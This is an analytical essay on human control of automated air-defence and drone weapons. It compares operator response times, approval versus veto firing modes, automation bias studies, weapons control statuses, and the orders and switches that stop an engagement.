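The buffer is extra time for the driver to stabilise the car and carry out any manoeuvre the situation requires. It also protects drivers who are slower than the designer predicted. Liang and colleagues used the budgets recommended by ten experiments to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. The recommended totals ranged from 5 to 15 seconds across the wider set of studies, partly because researchers judged success differently. One team set a maximum collision rate and found that drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to stay within it.

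A fast first response can be a bad sign. Drivers react sooner when they have less time, but they tend to overreact and drive worse. In Gold's experiment, cutting the time drivers had to take over from 7 seconds to 5 reduced the average time to first input from 2.89 seconds to 2.10. Timing only the first input would therefore make the hand-back seem better with the shorter warning.

An operator in a missile crew who is under pressure may press the hold-fire control within 2 seconds of an alarm without knowing whether the target is an airliner or a missile. If holding fire is safe, the press is useful because it may give the operator time to think. If the target is a missile, a reflex press can let it through.

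Giving operators more time stops helping at some point. Wan and Wu tested giving drivers from 3 to 60 seconds to take over and found 10 seconds acceptable, and other researchers found that very long lead times improved safety little. Drivers may also mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Weapon crews might do the same if they received a request about every distant track.

### From steering a car to identifying a target

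Studies of automated cars measure an easier handover than the one a missile crew faces. An alert prompts the driver to take over, so noticing the need takes little time. The driver can see the road directly, already knows how to steer and brake, and can feel at once whether the car has responded. A crew member who wants to veto a shot may get no prompt, sees the target only as a symbol, and has to establish what it is.

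Hawley and colleagues describe a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen that helps separate the parts that transfer from those that don't. Skill-based behaviour, such as typing a command into a familiar console, runs smoothly without conscious control. Rule-based behaviour follows a learned procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs when no rule fits and people have to reason their way to an answer.

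Steering and braking are mostly skill-based for an experienced driver, and so is working a familiar fire-control switch. The car figures should therefore be a reasonable guide to how quickly an alert operator can respond to an alarm with a simple action. Deciding whether an ambiguous track is friendly is often knowledge-based, so a driver's braking time is of little use in estimating how long that decision takes.

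Practice can move a decision from one kind of behaviour to another, so an expert may do automatically what a beginner does by consciously following a rule. The Red Sea captains who decided in 9 to 15 seconds were probably applying rehearsed rules for much of that time, so their figures don't show how long the same crews would have needed with an unfamiliar target.

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan say that Patriot operators in automatic mode have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Patriot radars working close together can put false targets on one another's screens, so the operator may have to find out whether a target is real and then whether it is friendly. Cummings and colleagues consider 15 seconds too short to do both, since checking a target's identity may mean contacting someone else.

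Fifteen seconds is more than five times the average car takeover time and matches the longest time budget recommended in the car research. If Cummings and colleagues are right, a designer who borrowed a generous figure from that research would still give a Patriot crew too little time. However, their claim is an expert judgement and isn't based on timing crews.

Patriot soldiers also said the difficulty lay in understanding the situation. Drzymala and colleagues asked them to rank eight known problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, averaging 6.9, followed by failure to take in and combine critical information, at 5.6. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, although warrant officers who specialised in the system worried about it more than others.

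This ranking can't show that slow reactions are unimportant, because the researchers drew up the list and didn't include them. The same interviews had a more informative open question, which asked the soldiers what single skill would most improve supervisory control. Of their 31 answers, eight were about knowledge of the system, seven about critical or adaptive thinking, and four about thinking faster.

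Weapon crews have some advantages over the drivers in these experiments. The drivers were often reading or talking on the phone, whereas a crew on duty is supposed to be watching. Crews are also trained and work in teams, and intelligence may warn them that an attack is likely. A crew that is already following a track has much less awareness to rebuild than a driver looking up from a book.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that anyone can predict performance there from experiments like the 18 pooled ones. They accept that the experiments were reasonably chosen, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and produce new behaviour that a simpler task would never reveal. They prefer to build up knowledge by observing the complex setting itself.

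That is a strong reason not to treat the sum of car and laboratory times as a crew's operator time. The average of 2.72 seconds is better used as a rough minimum for responding to a clear alert. Measuring how long identification takes requires timing crews in realistic engagements, including some with conflicting evidence.

### One person supervising several vehicles

So far the operator has had one decision to take back. When one person supervises several drones, a drone may also have to wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't realised that it needs help. Mitchell and colleagues divide this waiting time into three parts:

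- **Interaction:** the operator is dealing with the vehicle, and it waits while they understand the problem, solve it and send the answer.
- **Queueing:** the operator is dealing with another vehicle first.
- **Lost situation awareness:** the operator doesn't know that the vehicle needs attention.

Their formula adds up every wait of each kind:

Total waiting time = sum of interaction waits + sum of queueing waits + sum of lost-awareness waits

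In their example, one operator supervises two robots that need help at the same moment. The operator helps the first robot, and the second waits until the first is finished. As an invented illustration, suppose two armed drones, A and B, both need a decision, and each decision takes 20 seconds. The operator starts on A at once but, after finishing it, fails to notice for 30 seconds that B is waiting.

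| Wait | Drone A | Drone B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 20 s | 20 s | 40 s |
| Queueing | 0 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Lost situation awareness | 0 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| All waiting | 20 s | 70 s | 90 s |

If B had been 60 seconds from attacking a friendly vehicle, the operator would have answered too late to stop it. Without the 30 seconds of lost awareness, the operator would have answered after 40 seconds, in time to stop the attack.

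Mitchell and colleagues use waiting time to correct an older estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage, which researchers call fan-out. The original formula divides neglect time, meaning how long a vehicle can safely be left alone, by interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can be left for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, fan-out is 180 ÷ 20 + 1 = 10. But ten drones would keep the operator busy throughout each 200-second cycle. Earlier research cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests people shouldn't spend more than 70% of the time interacting, which would reduce the number to seven.

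The corrected formula includes the waits:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time − interaction waits) + 1

The subtraction avoids counting interaction waits twice, since interaction time already includes them. In the example with A and B, the average wait per drone is 10 seconds from queueing and 15 from lost awareness, so fan-out falls to 180 ÷ (20 + 10 + 15) + 1 = 5, half the original estimate. The drones wait longer for each decision, although the operator makes decisions as quickly as before.

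Mitchell and colleagues tested the model in a simulation in which one person supervised four highly autonomous drones ordered to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. They varied how much the computer helped and how often the plan changed. Across all conditions, most of the total waiting time came from lost situation awareness. Knowing sooner which drone needed a decision would therefore have saved more time than deciding faster.

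More help from the computer didn't always improve performance. Veto mode gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets by mistake. Operators performed worst with a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. They used it to try to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once, when they needed to deal with the next few events, and the extra work overwhelmed them.

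Mitchell and colleagues describe a separate study by Ruff and colleagues that also used four drones in veto mode and varied how long people had to override the computer. Shorter time limits increased workload and worsened performance. Participants often carried out the computer's recommendation themselves before it could act, so they were not using the veto as its designers intended.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on how much work each one requires. Cummings and Guerlain studied operators who could redirect simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but their performance and situation awareness fell significantly with 16. Those missiles flew themselves and needed only occasional new instructions. Mitchell and colleagues expect the limit to be lower for drones, which do more kinds of work and usually need more guidance.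 They also think it will be hard to keep operators from losing awareness, so better automation may raise the limit without removing it.

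## Choosing between approval, veto and limits set beforehand

A crew that needs 23 seconds to give an order can't approve a shot in an engagement that leaves only 20. Comparing the time available with the time operators need rules out some arrangements. To choose among the rest, the commander also has to consider what else the target could be and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For example, a crew with two minutes may be looking at an airliner, while a crew with ten seconds may be looking at something that can only be a missile.

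### A procedure for choosing

1. Work out the available time, allowing for several threats arriving together.
2. Estimate operator time from timed drills with confusing targets, and use a slow crew's time instead of the average.
3. Compare the two. If a slow crew can finish in time, both approval and veto are possible. If only faster crews can finish, a veto will still catch some errors, but approval will let some threats through. If no crew can finish, preset limits have to settle whether the weapon fires.
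4. List what else in that airspace could look like the target, and how often it appears.
5. Compare the cost of shooting something harmless with the cost of missing a real threat.
6. Decide what the weapon should do if the crew doesn't answer, then limit the targets, area, time and number of shots.

Some arithmetic links steps 4 and 5 to step 6. Let p be the probability that a target the weapon is ready to shoot is harmless. If the crew doesn't answer in time:

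Expected cost of firing = p × cost of a wrong shot

Expected cost of holding fire = (1 − p) × cost of a missed threat

Firing is therefore the cheaper default when:

p < cost of a missed threat ÷ (cost of a missed threat + cost of a wrong shot)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong shot wastes an interceptor worth 1 unit and a missed missile does 99 units of damage. The threshold is 99 ÷ (99 + 1), so the weapon should fire by default unless the target is more than 99% likely to be harmless. Now suppose a wrong shot would kill 300 airline passengers and a missed attack would kill 40 sailors. The threshold falls to 40 ÷ (40 + 300), so the weapon should hold fire if the target is more than about 12% likely to be harmless.

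This comparison covers only engagements in which the crew is late. If the crew always answered correctly and in time, the default would make no difference. But the choice of mode can also affect engagements in which the crew does answer, by changing how carefully it examines a target.

A commander will rarely know p accurately, and p can change within minutes if an airliner leaves its usual route. The calculation also treats passengers' and sailors' lives as interchangeable, which the law of war does not allow without qualification. It is more useful for choosing a default than for deciding close cases.

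### Three engagements

Veto mode suits a destroyer in open water that detects a ballistic missile, provided the sea and sky around it are empty. The Red Sea captains had 9 to 15 seconds to decide, and little else moves like a ballistic missile. A wrong shot would waste one interceptor, while a missed missile could destroy the ship. Preset limits should allow automatic fire only at fast, high targets in one sector and for a fixed period. Someone has to keep checking that the area is empty and cancel automatic fire when an aircraft or a fishing boat enters it.

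Near an airport, a drone flying at 50 m/s gives the operator much more time. If the defenders detect it 8 km away and must stop it at 2 km, they have 120 seconds. The machine and the interceptor need 20 of those, which leaves the operator 100. The track could be a light aircraft, a police helicopter or a hobbyist's drone, and a missile that misses may come down on people. The operator has time to call the control tower, so approval mode is the better choice, with a preset ban on firing across the runway approaches. If ten drones arrived together, the operator would have only 10 seconds for each. The commander could then add operators or allow automatic fire in a sector closed to all aircraft.

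An aircraft in mixed traffic is the hardest of these cases, even though it leaves the crew the most time. An aircraft detected at 70 km and approaching at 250 m/s takes 200 seconds to reach a limit of 20 km. If the machine and interceptor need 40 seconds, the crew has 160. The crew may spend all of that time on radio warnings and calls to other units and still not know what the aircraft is.

Two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite errors. In 1987, USS Stark didn't fire on an Iraqi jet that attacked it. A year later, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft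 descending. Approval mode is still the right choice where civilian and military aircraft share the airspace, because the weapon doesn't fire while the crew is undecided, but it can't protect an airliner if the crew is convinced that it is hostile.

| | Ballistic missile over empty sea | Drone near an airport | Aircraft in mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a person | 9 to 15 s | 100 s for one drone (invented distances) | 160 s (invented distances) |
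| What else it could be | Almost nothing | Light aircraft, helicopter, harmless drone | Airliner, friendly jet |
| Cost of a wrong shot | An interceptor | Deaths in the air or on the ground | Hundreds of deaths |
| Cost of a missed threat | Possibly the ship | Usually limited damage | Possibly the ship |
| If the crew doesn't answer | Fire | Hold | Hold, except in self-defence |
| Arrangement | Veto within tight limits | Approval, with no-fire areas | Approval, with outside checks on identity |

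### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence commanders already set limits in advance through an order called a weapons control status. The three statuses differ in what a crew must know about a target before firing.

| Status | Permitted targets | An unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only those attacking the unit, or those a commander specifically orders it to engage | Hold fire |
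| Weapons tight | Only those identified as hostile | Hold fire |
| Weapons free | Any not identified as friendly | May fire |

A commander can set different statuses for different kinds of target, such as tight for aircraft and free for missiles. Kahn and colleagues list these orders among the controls that commanders tailor to each theatre of war to reduce friendly fire.

A weapons control status limits which targets the system can fire at in either firing mode. For example, a Patriot battery in veto mode under "weapons tight" can fire without approval, but only at tracks identified as hostile.

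A weapons tight order permits firing on a friendly jet if the computer labels it hostile. Limits on area and time don't depend on the label, so they can stop some attacks that the order would allow. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) groups these limits with limits on target type, as controls on how a force uses the weapon. It adds controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and controls that let a person supervise and intervene. A force can combine all three kinds. In the empty-sea case, the limits on speed and sector restrict the weapon, a warning to shipping clears the area, and the veto gives the crew a last chance to object.

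Aegis, the U.S. Navy's counterpart to Patriot, lets a crew choose which steps to automate. According to Kahn and colleagues, operators can activate separate sets of rules, called doctrines. One sends an electronic query asking aircraft in a chosen area to identify themselves. Another labels tracks by features such as speed and position, and a third removes probable weather clutter from the screen. A doctrine called Auto SM flags threats for the crew to engage by hand, while Auto-Special fires at any threat that meets its preset conditions unless someone stops it. A crew can therefore automate clutter removal and still make the decision to fire, but a real aircraft that matched the conditions for clutter would disappear from the display.

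Preset limits typically fail when something happens that the person who set them didn't foresee. A commander may authorise automatic fire over an empty stretch of sea at noon, and a rescue helicopter may fly into it at two o'clock. Boulanin and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the weapon's surroundings trigger the attack, so the person who switched it on doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

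The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, describes a Cold War false alarm. Soviet computers registered incoming missiles and rated the data as highly reliable. The officer on duty declined to report an attack, and there were no missiles. A preset rule to respond whenever reliability was high would have called for a response, because the person who wrote it would not have imagined a false alarm with the highest rating.

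### How approval becomes routine assent

An operator in approval mode can press the button every time without really deciding anything. Automation bias makes this more likely. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine didn't raise an alert. Approval mode mainly risks errors of commission, since the machine always presents something to accept. Veto mode also risks errors of omission, because a crew may take the absence of an alarm to mean that the shot is sound.

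Organisations can encourage operators to trust a system's labels. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Navy's practice, in which several qualified sailors help identify a track, with the Army's earlier approach to Patriot. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. In some of the Patriot incidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a mislabelled track. Approval mode left the decision to the crew, who had learned to trust the label.

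Experiments show the same tendency under more controlled conditions. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, cites one on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. He reports that operators who approved computer recommendations were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a simulated targeting task with computer aids that sometimes made mistakes. Some aids only organised information, while others recommended what to do. When the aids were usually right, a wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When the aids failed more often, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. Operators may therefore need to check a targeting aid that is nearly always right more than they feel inclined to.

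A much larger experiment used a task closer to air defence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

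People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those advised by the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge, and 16% for those who knew most. People who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to take advice more than automation bias.

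Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined responses to good and bad advice separately in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

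Those percentages understate how often bad advice misled people, because the totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model that used only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The researchers also counted about 45% of trials in each group as rejections of correct advice. That figure is probably too high, because they counted advice as followed only if a person changed their answer, so they seem to have counted people who were already right as rejecting the advice.

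The cadets' training may explain why they did better than the civilians, but the comparison can't prove it because the cadets had volunteered, were better at the practice task, and took the test three years later. The difference remained after the model controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The test did not measure errors of omission.

Both experiments may also underestimate automation bias in a missile crew, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label first. A crew could identify the target before looking at the label, as the participants did, but this would take longer, so it suits the drone near the airport and not the ballistic missile.

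### Approval and veto compared in experiments

Few experiments have directly compared approval with veto. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones while hunting for targets. They worked by hand, by approving the computer's proposals, or with a veto over them. Approval gave the best performance and situation awareness, which suggests that more automation can be worse than a moderate amount. However, Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff's group found no difference between approval and veto.

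Cummings and Mitchell also describe more fully what appears to be the four-drone simulation that Mitchell and colleagues used to study waiting time. Twelve people, some with military or pilot experience, trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions. The simulation had four versions. In the most basic, a table listed the schedule, and the operator armed and fired each drone's weapons. In the most automated, the computer did both, and the operator could veto the action using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand.

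Operators using the veto had thirty seconds, twice the most that the Red Sea captains had, and still showed signs of automation bias. This fits the earlier finding that veto mode led to more attacks on friendly targets. But the trial was small. Twelve people did two sessions each, for a total of 24, or only six per version if the researchers divided them evenly. A few careless operators could have produced much of the difference.

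A veto is meant to let one operator supervise more drones by removing the need to handle every routine action. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) found that even in a highly automated veto system, delays from lost situation awareness cut the number of drones one operator could handle by 36%, compared with a calculation that ignored waiting.

These results suggest that a designer shouldn't choose a veto merely to reduce workload, because the operator still has to know what each drone is about to do. They don't establish that either mode is better in general, and all of the trials involved drones attacking targets on a schedule. A crew defending a ship has less control over when decisions arrive, and may be killed if it holds fire.

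### Who changes the level of automation

A weapon can change modes during a mission. With adaptable automation, the operator changes how much the machine does. With adaptive automation, the machine makes the change itself when it detects a trigger, such as an emergency or an overloaded operator. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) explains that an operator using adaptive automation keeps some control by setting rules before the mission for when the operator or the machine takes precedence.

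Patriot's mode switch and the Aegis doctrines are adaptable, since crews turn them on and off. The crew therefore knows which mode it has chosen, at least at first, but changing modes is an extra task that is likely to be needed when the crew is busiest. Adaptive automation removes that task by changing modes itself, but the crew may not notice the change and may act on a wrong belief about the mode, an error called mode confusion. Adaptive automation also tends to take over when many tracks are on the screen, which in mixed traffic may be when the computer is most likely to mislabel one.

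Barnes and colleagues describe a missile defence system that an operator can override until a time limit, after which it acts automatically. This is a veto with a fixed waiting period, like the one in the earlier worked example, even if the time before the limit feels like approval.

Some laboratory evidence supports designing the machine to return tasks to its operators deliberately. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. At first, participants were poor at spotting the automation's failures. Some groups then took manual control of the gauges for 10 minutes, and after the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures. An air defence crew might also benefit from identifying tracks by hand at intervals during a quiet watch. Watching gauges is simpler than identifying aircraft, so the size of the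 benefit could be quite different.

Designers must also decide whether the computer should suggest a change in automation or impose it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes an experiment comparing the two. The researchers expected imposed changes to work better for analysing information and making decisions, and partial human control to work better for gathering information and carrying out actions. They also expected that having to accept or reject each suggestion would add to the operator's work. In a weapon, imposing changes to how decisions are made would let the computer take over the decision that approval mode reserves for a person. Barnes and colleagues are more cautious. They consider filtering information a good task to automate, but say that choosing an action with important consequences usually requires human oversight.

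A design can combine the two approaches by letting the weapon change its own level only towards caution. For example, if an airliner entered the sector, the weapon would switch itself from veto to approval and alert the crew. Only an operator could switch it back. However, a crew that missed the alert would lose the automatic protection it was counting on.

### Whether setting limits counts as judgement

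Sharkey rejects both approval and a brief veto. He sorts the control of weapons into five levels, whose numbers do not match Sheridan's.

| Sharkey's level | Who decides | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
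| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey draws on the psychology of fast and slow thinking to argue that people given only a few seconds to veto an attack can't reason about it deliberately. Deliberate reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, and pressure easily disrupts it. People then fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, and tend to ignore doubt, invent intentions, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. They might see men loading rakes onto a truck, for example, and take the rakes for rifles.

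His second objection to the veto is that letting an attack go ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it undermines long-standing presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. A longer veto period would address his point about fast thinking but not this one, because the attack would still go ahead if the operator were undecided.

Defenders of automatic air defence reply that the commander made the judgement earlier. A commander who permits fire only at objects above a certain speed, in one sector and for one hour, has already considered what might be there and whom a mistake might hurt. The commander also did this while no missile was in the air, when slow reasoning works best. Jensen and Sharp report a related argument that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis before an attack but doesn't require a human to do it. Some states and the International Committee of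 the Red Cross hold that the law does require human input.

The experiments on automation bias support Sharkey's claim that approval is often shallow, but not his conclusion that it is always unacceptable. Most people in the aircraft tests did not follow wrong advice, even with only seconds to identify each aircraft. Sharkey accepts level 2 if the operator has time to think, and it seems the same condition could make level 3 acceptable. The Italian crew that watched a drone for several miles before firing had time to look for contrary evidence.

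His main example, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, also supports his case less well than he suggests. He blames them on the demands of a fast veto, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that in some of that year's incidents the operator had to approve the shot. Those incidents support his objection to approval more than his objection to the veto.

Less direct evidence supports the defenders' claim. None of the experiments described here tested how well a commander's preset limits predict what a weapon will meet. The automatic logic that Patriot inherited from Safeguard gives some reason to doubt it, because the logic's designers set the conditions in advance for very different surroundings.

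Much of the disagreement is about whether a judgement about a class of targets is good enough for each target in it. Over an empty sea, it nearly is, because almost anything that fits the limits will be a missile. In mixed traffic, an attacking jet, a friendly jet and an airliner might all fit the same limits, so a commander who has judged the class has not yet judged the aircraft on the screen. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest over an empty sea, where a veto matters least. Mixed traffic gives Sharkey's argument its strongest case, and there a crew usually has more time than a brief veto allows.

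Some who accept automatic weapons still want a person to be able to step in when the preset limits no longer fit. Jensen and Sharp say states must build command pathways for this. They expect operators to hesitate to override the machine, especially if it has usually been right, and want armed forces to stress that overriding it is sometimes desirable. They would also hold a person responsible for an unjustified override that made matters worse. That rule could discourage justified overrides too, because an operator who fears punishment for stopping a shot, but not for letting one go ahead, has a reason not to intervene.

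## The orders and switches that stop an engagement

An operator who decides to intervene must also choose how much of the weapon to stop. Rejecting one target keeps the rest of the defence working, but the operator must first identify the right target. Standing down every launcher avoids that step but leaves nothing to fire at a real missile. Between these extremes, a crew can exclude one kind of target or one area, take the weapon out of automatic mode, or block all firing while the radar keeps tracking.

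### What each measure stops

Only an abort affects a missile that has already left the launcher. The other measures prevent further shots.

| Measure | What it stops | What continues | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one target | New shots at that track | Fire at every other track | A mark on the track |
| Exclude a class or sector | New shots at anything of that type or in that area | Fire at everything else | The rule shows as off, and matching tracks leave the list of targets |
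| Leave automatic mode | New shots without the crew's approval | Tracking, ranking and approved shots | The next target appears as a request |
| Inhibit firing | All new shots | Detection and tracking | A signal from the firing circuit, not only from the switch |
| Stand launchers down | New shots from those launchers | Tracking, target selection and any launcher still ready | Each launcher reports standby |
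| Abort a missile in flight | That missile | The weapon's ability to fire again | The missile breaks up or turns away on radar |

Some U.S. air defence displays mark a stop on one target with two letters attached to its symbol. The U.S. Department of Defense's standard for these symbols, *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, lists CE for cease engage, EH for engage hold, HF for hold fire and CF for cease fire. Engage hold applies to units that can fire automatically, and means that automatic engagement of that target is on hold. The letters show which status the computer has applied, but not whether a missile in flight has responded.

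The mark is also attached to a track, not to the aircraft. If the radar loses an aircraft and picks it up again as a new track, the mark has to carry over, or the operator will need to reject the same aircraft twice.

A commander can restrict fire at a whole class of target by changing its weapons control status. Stopping fire in one area may require a different order. Where friendly fighters and ground-based missiles share a zone, American forces use "redwood hot" to let the missile units fire into it without further coordination, and "redwood cold" to end that permission.

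Leaving automatic mode gives the crew control over every shot, but the crew must then make every decision itself. If it switches modes because of one doubtful track, it has to divide its time among all the waiting tracks.

A firing inhibit blocks the command to fire between the computer and the launcher or gun. It works best as a separate circuit, because if it is only a setting in the computer that chose the target, one software fault could make that computer both select a friendly aircraft and fail to apply the inhibit.

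Putting launchers in standby has a similar effect later in the engagement. Hawley writes that after the first Patriot shootdown of 2003, units did this while leaving the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before a missile launched. The computer still selected targets, but it couldn't engage one until at least one launcher returned to ready. According to an older U.S. Army manual, a battery can have up to eight launchers, so the crew has to check that all of them are in standby.

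An abort may affect only one missile, but it is the last measure available and the crew can't reverse it.

### What the orders mean

Crews often hear the order to stop over the radio, so everyone on the circuit has to understand it the same way. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) lists the short code words that the U.S. armed services have agreed to share and marks those whose meaning differs in NATO.

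| Order | Targets covered | New shots | Missiles in flight | NATO meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement | One specified target | Stop | Continue to intercept | Differs |
| Hold fire | One designated target | Stop | Destroy | Differs |
| Cease fire | No particular target | Stop, and don't open fire | Continue to intercept | No difference marked |
| Skip it | One indicated track | The named unit doesn't engage | Not stated | No difference marked |
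| Weapons hold | All | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Not stated | Differs |

The order for a crew that has just launched at a friendly aircraft is "hold fire", because "cease fire" would prevent a second shot but let the first missile continue. "Abort" would not work either, because in ALSSA's list it means ending an attack before weapons release.

The entry for "cease engagement" is less clear than the table suggests. Its general definition tells air defence units to stop acting against a specified target. The sentence that lets missiles in flight continue is in a second part, which ALSSA labels for combat between aircraft. A ground or ship crew would probably read the order the same way, but that is too uncertain when a missile is seconds from an aircraft.

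"Hold fire" and "weapons hold" sound alike but have different effects. Weapons hold permits self-defence, so a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack could keep firing without disobeying the order. If an officer shouts only "hold", the crew must guess which order applies.

The display standard attaches a cease fire status to an individual track, whereas ALSSA's spoken order names no target. The standard also lets either the operator or the system impose hold fire, so an operator may see HF beside a track even though nobody in the room imposed it. Before lifting it, the crew needs to know what imposed it and why.

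"Break engage" is probably a Navy term, because it is missing from ALSSA's list, which leaves out codes used by only one service. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites a Navy investigation which found that a battle watch captain failed for almost five minutes to order break engage, hold fire or cease fire during the USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024. The name suggests an end to action against one target, much like "cease engagement", whose air-to-air definition uses nearly the same words. However, this similarity doesn't establish what happens to a missile already in flight.

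Gunners use a separate order, "check fire", which calls for an immediate pause and may require coordination before firing resumes. ALSSA lists it for fire at surface targets from ships, aircraft or the ground, but not for air defence. A warship's crew may use both surface-fire and air-defence terms on the same day. ALSSA also marks "check fire" as a term that NATO doesn't use. Americans use "weapons" to set the control status, while NATO uses it to ask what munitions a unit has. A multinational force should therefore agree before an operation on one phrase for "stop shooting" and another for "destroy the missile".

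An acknowledgement is weak evidence that an order worked. In ALSSA's list, "roger" means only that someone received the transmission, explicitly not that they complied. A useful reply reports the result, for example that the track is on hold, that every launcher is in standby, or that the missile has broken up. A crew that can't comply replies "unable", so the sender at least knows to try something else.

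### Patriot, Aegis and close-in guns

According to published accounts, a Patriot operator can stop a single engagement by overriding it or aborting the missile in flight, or can act more broadly by changing the firing mode or putting launchers in standby. Hawley's complaint that automatic mode is nearly all-or-none concerns the lack of options between these two levels.

Aegis gives its crew more choice, because they can turn individual doctrines on and off. Deactivating the Auto-Special doctrine for one sector could therefore end automatic fire there but not elsewhere.

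Several rules may cover the same airspace. If two of them match a helicopter, switching off one won't protect it. The crew needs a display that shows, for any track, whether the weapon can still fire at it, so that they don't have to check each rule.

A close-in gun, such as the U.S. Navy's Phalanx, has no equivalent of hold fire because nobody can stop a shell once it has been fired. Cease fire only keeps the gun from firing more rounds. The useful stops all come before the gun fires. Operators can keep it out of automatic operation, exclude a sector, or inhibit its fire while a friendly helicopter is close.

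For such a weapon, the crew may also have to move whatever is in danger. The code "scram" can mean that a friendly fighter must break off an intercept and take immediate evasive action, because missiles or other fighters are engaging the aircraft it is chasing. Moving the fighter away works without any command to the weapon, but it doesn't correct a wrong identification.

### When nobody answers

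The comparison of costs in the previous section gave a default for a crew that has not acted at all. A crew that puts a target on hold and then falls silent is a different case. Its hold is evidence that something looked wrong, so the target is now more likely to be harmless than it was before. How much more likely depends on how selective the crew is:

Chance the target is harmless after a hold = h × p ÷ [h × p + r × (1 − p)]

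Here p is the chance, before the hold, that the target is harmless, h is the share of harmless targets that the crew puts on hold, and r is the share of real threats it puts on hold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of targets are harmless, and that the crew presses hold on 60% of those and on 2% of real threats. After a hold, the chance that the target is harmless rises from 1% to about 23%. In the earlier airliner example, the weapon should fire by default only if that chance is below about 12%, so it should fire if the crew has done nothing, but keep holding if the crew pressed hold and then stopped responding. Where a wrong shot wastes only an interceptor, the threshold was 99%, so firing remains the better default even after a hold.

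The result depends on the crew using the control sparingly. If the crew puts a hold on 20% of real threats instead of 2%, a hold raises the chance to only about 3%, and firing is again the default with the lower expected loss in both cases.

Near civilian traffic, a hold should normally last until a person releases it. Against ballistic missiles over an empty sea, a designer could let the hold expire at the last moment for a useful shot, after warning the operator. In the worked example of the 300 m/s missile, the last order to fire came 46 seconds after detection, so a warning at 36 seconds would give the operator 10 seconds to extend the hold.

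The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85 Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a manual from the 1990s, also tells units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode, because the designers built the system for that and operators have very little time to decide. It gives no reason to apply the same default to aircraft.

### Steps and authority

Stopping should take fewer steps than firing, since a crew can usually undo a stop but not a hit. A Patriot shot involves an officer who decides and an assistant who fires, but a hold needn't involve both. If either can impose a hold alone, the crew loses no time when the other is looking at another screen or talking to headquarters.

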